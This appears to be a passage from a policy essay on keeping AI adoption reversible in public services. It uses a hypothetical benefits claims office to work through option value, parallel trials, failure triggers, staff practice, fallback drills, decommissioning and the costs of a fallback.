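The claims office has a similar choice. Suppose the redesign would save £1 million in its first year. The system then has a 60% chance of working, which would save another £10 million over the following ten years, and a 40% chance of failing, which would cost £12 million over the same period because the office can't go back. Redesigning now is worth 1 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12, or £2.2 million on average. If the office waits a year while a neighbouring office tries the system, it gives up the first £1 million but redesigns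 only if the system works. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or £6 million on average.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of the open choice in a form that amounts to:

option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

B is the later benefit of redesigning, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the average result if the office learns B before it chooses, and the second is the result if it must choose before learning B. Here they are £6 million and £1.2 million, so the option value is £4.8 million. It can't be negative, because an office that learns more can still make the choice it would have made anyway. OECD's *Quasi-option value* favours counting only the net gain from waiting, which also allows for the lost first-year saving and comes to £6 million − £2.2 million, or £3.8 million.

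Waiting is worth something only if the office learns from it, and nobody learns anything if every office waits for its neighbour. Being able to go back also limits the risk. If the office could return to clerks for £2 million after a bad first year, redesigning now would be worth 1 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2, or £6.2 million, slightly more than waiting. With these figures, the office should redesign at once if going back costs less than £2.5 million. A reversibility requirement could therefore speed up some adoption, although its critics would expect only delay.

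Researchers have rarely measured option values. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, the option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. An agency should likewise estimate its ordinary costs accurately before it relies on an argument about option value.

### Recording checks before removing them

The office would first find out what its clerks do that the manual doesn't mention. Wu and colleagues propose a workflow record for each process, starting with how the work was done before and what it was for. The record then covers what the AI may do, where people can override it, how staff handle unusual cases and outages, and the total effort, including checking and repairs.

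If the office copied the first part from its manual, it would leave out the phone call about the rent. It could instead watch clerks for several weeks, ask them to note any query they make that no procedure requires, and look for claims whose figures changed between application and payment. It could also plant claims with known mistakes and see which mistakes the clerks catch. For each check it finds, the office should record whether the new process keeps it, replaces it with a rule or drops it, and who approved the choice.

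An inspector could then enter a claim with a monthly rent of £120 and see how the new system handles it. This is a better test than reading the list, because a consultant could produce a convincing list in an afternoon by rewording the manual. Clerks may also leave checks off the list, since they are describing their jobs to the people who plan to abolish those jobs. The inspector should talk to several clerks in private, including some who have left, and ask each for a check that isn't on the list. If most of them can name one, the office hasn't finished the list.

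### Running the old and new processes together

Even an honest record will miss some tacit knowledge, so the office also needs to compare the clerks' decisions with the software's. For a trial period, both would decide the same claims, without the clerks seeing the software's answers. An experienced person would then investigate every disagreement.

Wu and colleagues outline a similar trial for social surveys, with a fixed questionnaire, a human interviewer and an AI interviewer that adapts its questions. They would measure response rates, the accuracy of the results and the time researchers spend reviewing them. They would also record the questions the AI asked, because a change of wording can change the answers.

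At £30,000 a year each, keeping the 37 clerks for three more months would cost the office about £278,000. A trial from April to June would miss the problem with the school cook's claim, which goes wrong only after the summer holidays. A full-year trial would catch it but would cost £1.11 million, as much as the redesign saves in a year. The office could instead run both processes for three months and put old claims from the other nine months through the software. This would reveal the error in the cook's average, but it wouldn't show what a clerk might have learned by phoning somebody.

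The proof would be a file containing the clerk's and the software's answers for every claim, the final decision, and the reason for each disagreement. Managers who wanted a good result could let the clerks see the software's answers first, leave out difficult claims, or blame every disagreement on the clerk. An inspector should check that the file contains every claim that arrived, and have someone independent decide a sample of the disputed claims again. The clerks should not receive layoff notices until the trial is over. Otherwise the office may have to launch a bad system because its staff are leaving, as happened with Phoenix.

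### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Once the savings are in the budget, managers have a reason to explain away bad results. The office should therefore decide before launch which results would make it restrict or stop the system. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, proposes a delegation registry that lists each task given to AI, how much autonomy the AI has, why, and how well it has performed. A named person is accountable for every output.

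Under Bara's rules, AI loses autonomy faster than it gains it. A team that reviews every output must complete at least five work cycles with few errors and no critical ones before it may switch to checking samples. It must return to closer review after one critical error, or after two cycles in a row with too many errors. Any team member can order the return without formal approval.

These rules would not allow the claims office's redesign if a wrong award counts as a serious legal or financial error. For such tasks, a person must review every output, however good the AI's record is, and three reviewers can't properly review 800 claims a week. The office might argue that a wrong award is only a moderately serious error because it can correct the award. Bara would then allow sampling, but recommends starting with 20% of outputs, or 160 claims a week, which would take eight clerks to decide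 again from scratch.

A smaller sample can still support a useful trigger. For example, the office could run a blind check of 150 random claims a month and restrict the system if it finds at least five wrong awards in each of two consecutive months.

| True error rate | Chance of five or more errors in one month | Chance in two given months running |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 3% |
| 6% | 95% | 90% |

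Requiring two bad months prevents most false alarms but delays the response to a real problem. The office could respond in stages, first reviewing more claims, then suspending automatic payments, and returning all the work to clerks only if the problem continues. The office also needs triggers that don't depend on statistics. A reviewer who notices strange payslips from one warehouse should be able to suspend automatic decisions for that employer's staff the same day.

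An inspector would ask for the original limits, the monthly results, and a record of what managers did each time the results crossed a limit. Managers could avoid acting by raising a limit after a bad month or by reclassifying wrong awards as "incomplete applications". Any change to the limits should therefore require a written reason and approval from someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings.

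### Keeping named people in practice

A trigger is useless if nobody can take over the work. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends that military and aerospace operators regularly work without AI. Their employers would measure how well they perform and report it alongside the condition of their equipment. The paper warns that rules that require a person to be present but not to stay competent produce "compliance theater".

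How much practice people need is uncertain. When the AI is very capable in Park and colleagues' model of skill loss, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without it (which they compare to one day a week) preserves 92% more ability than having no such rule. But under their equation, with the invented rates used earlier for a benefits clerk, a clerk with an ability of 0.8 who decides only a fifth of claims unaided keeps getting worse. The clerk would have to decide two-thirds of claims unaided to stay at that level, so a fixed 20% rule could easily be too weak.

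Under the model, an office might also preserve the skill with less unaided work by keeping one clerk in practice instead of all of them. If five clerks each spend one day a week without AI, all five may lose skill. If one clerk instead works entirely without AI, the total unaided hours are the same, but that clerk keeps improving. The office would need a second person in training in case the first one leaves, and would have to accept that most of its staff could not do the job without AI.

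As proof, the office could give the inspector a list of names, with the number of claims each person had decided unaided in the past three months and their error rates. The inspector would choose someone from the list and watch them decide a few claims. A dishonest list might include people who had moved to other departments, or who quietly used the AI on the day they were supposed to work without it. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) warns that an institution is losing its fallback if people produce more with AI while their unaided performance gets worse. An office that measures only output would take this for an improvement because it wouldn't see the decline in unaided performance.

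### Testing the fallback

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a documented fallback with no staff or money is not a control. It calls a fallback "fictional" if the organisation has closed the manual process or let it decay. An organisation can find out whether its fallback works only by using it.

A demanding test is whether an institution could run without AI for 72 hours, starting this week and under realistic pressure. Staff would also measure how long they need to bring the work within agreed limits once the AI is off, known as the time to safe manual control.

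In a hypothetical exercise at a chemical plant, AI has chosen the settings of a distillation column for three years. The column starts to swing between extremes, so the operators switch the AI off. The automatic emergency shutdown still works. The operators expect to steady the column within 15 to 30 minutes, but they need considerably longer because they no longer have software to sort the alarms and one junior operator has never run the column without AI. An imaginary exercise can't show how long a real plant would take, so managers should set a target, such as 30 minutes, and time a real drill against it.

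A 72-hour drill would be too easy a test for the claims office. About 480 claims would arrive over three working days and the three reviewers would decide 36, but few applicants would notice such a short delay. The office needs to know how long it would take before it could decide claims as fast as they arrive, with an acceptable error rate. A full drill lasting a month would show this but leave almost 3,000 people waiting. The office could instead send 40 claims a week to two people who have only the fallback tools, and separately find out how many former clerks would return. It could also rehearse paying applicants with no income a provisional amount that it would correct later.

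Managers could make a drill look good by choosing a quiet week, borrowing staff from another office, or leaving the document reader switched on. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* notes that a fallback has to work when time is short and the best person to help is busy. The inspector should therefore choose the date and send the most experienced clerk home, then judge the drill by the time taken, the number of claims decided, the backlog, and the errors found in a later check. After a real failure, the AI should at first only make recommendations while people decide, so that the office can compare its recommendations with their decisions before restarting automatic payments.

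### Completing the withdrawal

A system's effects remain after it is switched off. Frimpong calls these effects "AI debris" and divides them into six kinds, with a question to identify each. The table applies the questions to the claims office.

| What remains | Question | Example in the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Do outsiders distrust the institution even if the system never affected them? | People entitled to benefits don't apply |
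| Unclear responsibility | Can the institution name who is responsible for putting things right? | The office and its supplier each refer complaints to the other |
| Lost ability | Could staff do the old task competently today? | New clerks don't know which rents are implausible |
| Bad data | Do records still contain the system's classifications? | Next year's claim starts from the wrong rent |
| Altered procedure | Does the work still assume that the system's output exists? | A clerk can't open a file without a confidence score |
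| Unrepaired harm | Are particular people still suffering from past decisions? | The school cook is still repaying £3,600 |

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool shows that it can be unclear when a system has ended. Frimpong cites reports that a reduced version stayed in limited use into 2018, after the project had ended. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority stopped using its risk model in 2019, but in 2021 the government had still compensated fewer than half of the recognised victims.

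Frimpong's decommissioning protocol starts with a signed decision to withdraw the system. The institution then preserves the system's outputs and logs, compares its intended use with its actual use, and reviews errors and near misses. It checks its data, procedures and staff for each kind of debris, gives people a way to challenge past decisions, and names an officer responsible for the remaining risks. Finally, it makes corrections, explains them to the public and changes its purchasing rules. An auditor can request evidence of each step, such as an archive of decisions, a comparison of procedures before and after, or a report on how the institution resolved complaints.

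Frimpong warns of "paper compliance", in which an institution has all the documents but can't act on them. For example, the claims office could close its compensation scheme after writing to every affected applicant, even if most letters went to old addresses. An inspector should pick 50 of those applicants and check whether each has received the right amount and whether their file still contains the error.

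Under the protocol, institutions would also have to collect the evidence most likely to be used against them, so Frimpong doubts that many would adopt it voluntarily. An organisation that openly documents its failure puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that don't, so buyers would have to put the protocol in contracts or regulators would have to require it. Frimpong also wants some legal protection for honest reporting, as in aviation, because otherwise only organisations with little to hide would take part. This protection should cover a clerk who reports a faulty rule, but not officials who conceal legal advice, as some did during Robodebt.

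### What it would cost the claims offices

Suppose an agency has redesigned 30 offices like the claims office, saving 37 salaries in each and £33.3 million a year in total. It spends £50,000 a year per office on a fallback of one practising clerk, drills and an up-to-date manual. That comes to £1.5 million a year, or £7.5 million over five years.

If the agency had to return to human decisions without a fallback, recruiting and retraining would cost £2 million per office, or £60 million in total. With a fallback, it would have clerks who can teach, working software and a list of former staff, so a return would cost £15 million. The fallback therefore saves £45 million if the agency needs it. Ignoring interest, it is worth buying if:

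p × £45 million > £7.5 million

Here p is the chance that the agency will need to go back within five years. The break-even value of p is 7.5/45, or 16.7%, which is about 3.6% a year. The result depends heavily on the invented figures.

| Change to the example | Saving if the agency needs to go back | Break-even chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | £45 million | 16.7% |
| The fallback costs £3 million a year | £45 million | 33.3% |
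| Three offices also run both processes for three months | £45 million | 18.5% |
| The fallback works badly, so a prepared return costs £45 million | £15 million | 50% |
| Without a fallback, the agency would keep a faulty system that costs it £40 million | £25 million | 30% |
| Harm to applicants is included | £90 million | 8.3% |

The basic calculation assumes that the agency would go back at any price, and the row about a faulty system corrects this. If keeping the system would cost £40 million, the agency wouldn't spend £60 million to go back, so the fallback saves less money than the basic calculation implies. But the fallback also means the agency can afford to leave a faulty system that it would otherwise keep.

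The last row covers costs outside the agency's budget. The 30 offices receive about 1.25 million claims a year. If an unprepared return delayed a year's claims and each applicant lost an average of £40 in overdraft charges and interest, applicants would lose £50 million in total. If a prepared return delayed only three months' claims, at an average loss of £16 each, the total would be £5 million. The fallback would therefore also save applicants £45 million.

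If the chance of needing to go back is 10%, an agency that considers only its own budget will reject the fallback, while one that also considers the effects on applicants will pay for it. This is the main economic argument for making reversibility a legal duty. It also partly answers Croy, since the agency only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. That is still hard to judge. Survey results on rehiring vary too much to help, so the agency would have to start with a rough estimate and revise it as its monthly samples came in.

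### Idle staff, cheaper rivals and slower service

The 30 clerks could carry out the blind checks that the agency needs anyway, covering about 2,600 claims a month between them. That would answer a finance minister who objects to paying them for work that software does at a fraction of the cost. Keeping the clerks after several good years is harder. Bara observes that oversight becomes harder to justify as AI improves, and admits that teams under pressure may drop planted errors and periods of human-only work first. Bara has not tested the framework in the field, so nobody knows how long teams would keep to it.

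Private companies have to worry about rivals that don't pay for a fallback. The fallback takes only 4.5% of what the agency saves, but that could matter to a business with narrow profit margins. Genus and Stirling note that competition can lead everyone to improve the same technology and stop exploring alternatives. A law requiring fallbacks would put domestic competitors on equal terms but wouldn't bind foreign ones. Companies could reduce the cost by sharing a team of trained staff, as long as their systems don't all fail together. If 30 offices used the same model and it failed everywhere, a shared team of 30 clerks could decide only 600 of the 24,000 claims that arrive each week.

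Human work may also be worse. If clerks make mistakes in 6% of claims and the software in 2%, a drill that gives 800 applicants human decisions would cause about 32 additional wrong awards. The claims office can mostly avoid this by checking the clerks' decisions against the software before paying, and a hospital can practise on old scans. During a real failure, the alternative is a faulty system or no service, so clerks with a 6% error rate might be an improvement. If the software is so much better that people could never produce acceptable results, the institution should stop treating them as a fallback.

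For some tasks, no human team could take over. A bank can't employ enough people to check millions of card payments for fraud while customers stand at the till. *The AI Resilience Gap* recommends that organisations in this position plan their exit from the supplier and, where possible, connect the model through an interface that lets them swap it for another. Swapping models gives limited protection if both have the same flaw. The bank could also prepare a simpler service, with fixed rules and a low spending limit, that people can understand and supervise. This would inconvenience customers but still let them buy essentials such as food.

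### Which level for which institution?

A full requirement would be wasteful for most uses of AI. *When Not to Automate* (2026) scores jobs to help decide which ones to leave to people. Part of the score depends on whether a manual backup exists and how long the organisation can manage without the job. On this part, a job scores about 0.84 out of 1 if it has no backup and can stop for only an hour, and 0.15 if it has a backup and can stop for 48 hours. Another part is the cost of bringing back human oversight divided by €500,000, capped at 1.

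These are sensible things to measure, but the scoring has gaps. An untested manual scores the same as a team that practises every month. Because of the cost limit, a return costing £2 million also scores the same as one costing £60 million. And the downtime measure is based on how long the organisation can tolerate, which may be much longer than an applicant with no income can wait.

A regulator should also ask whether the people affected can go elsewhere, and whether the institution can undo a wrong decision. An office that underpaid a benefit can pay the missing money later, though it can't always repair the harm the underpayment caused. Correcting the record after a hospital misses a cancer doesn't undo the mistake. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that AI agents need stricter limits on actions with lasting effects, such as making a financial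 trade or deleting a database, than on drafting an email.

| Service | Level of reversal | What the institution should have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Product recommendations in an online shop | Stopping | The shop still works with recommendations off |
| Customer service at a company with competitors | Stopping and replacing | Customers can reach a person, and another supplier's system works |
| Card fraud checks | Stopping and replacing | A second system and a simpler set of rules have both passed a test |
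| Mortgage decisions | Replacing, with restoring for disputed cases | Loan officers still decide some applications from the beginning |
| Benefit claims | Restoring | Staff can handle urgent claims within days and all claims within a stated number of months |
| Urgent hospital scans | Restoring | Doctors can read them without AI within a safe time |

These levels are judgements, and an institution could need a higher level for part of its work. For example, a shop that uses AI to dismiss staff should be able to return dismissal decisions to people, even if its AI product recommendations need only an off switch.

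*The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services running during an AI-related interruption. Existing rules on exit and recovery do not go as far as requiring them to keep those services running without AI. The proposal would also extend this planning to regulators, who must be able to work without any system they can order to stop, because they may hesitate to give the order if they depend on it.
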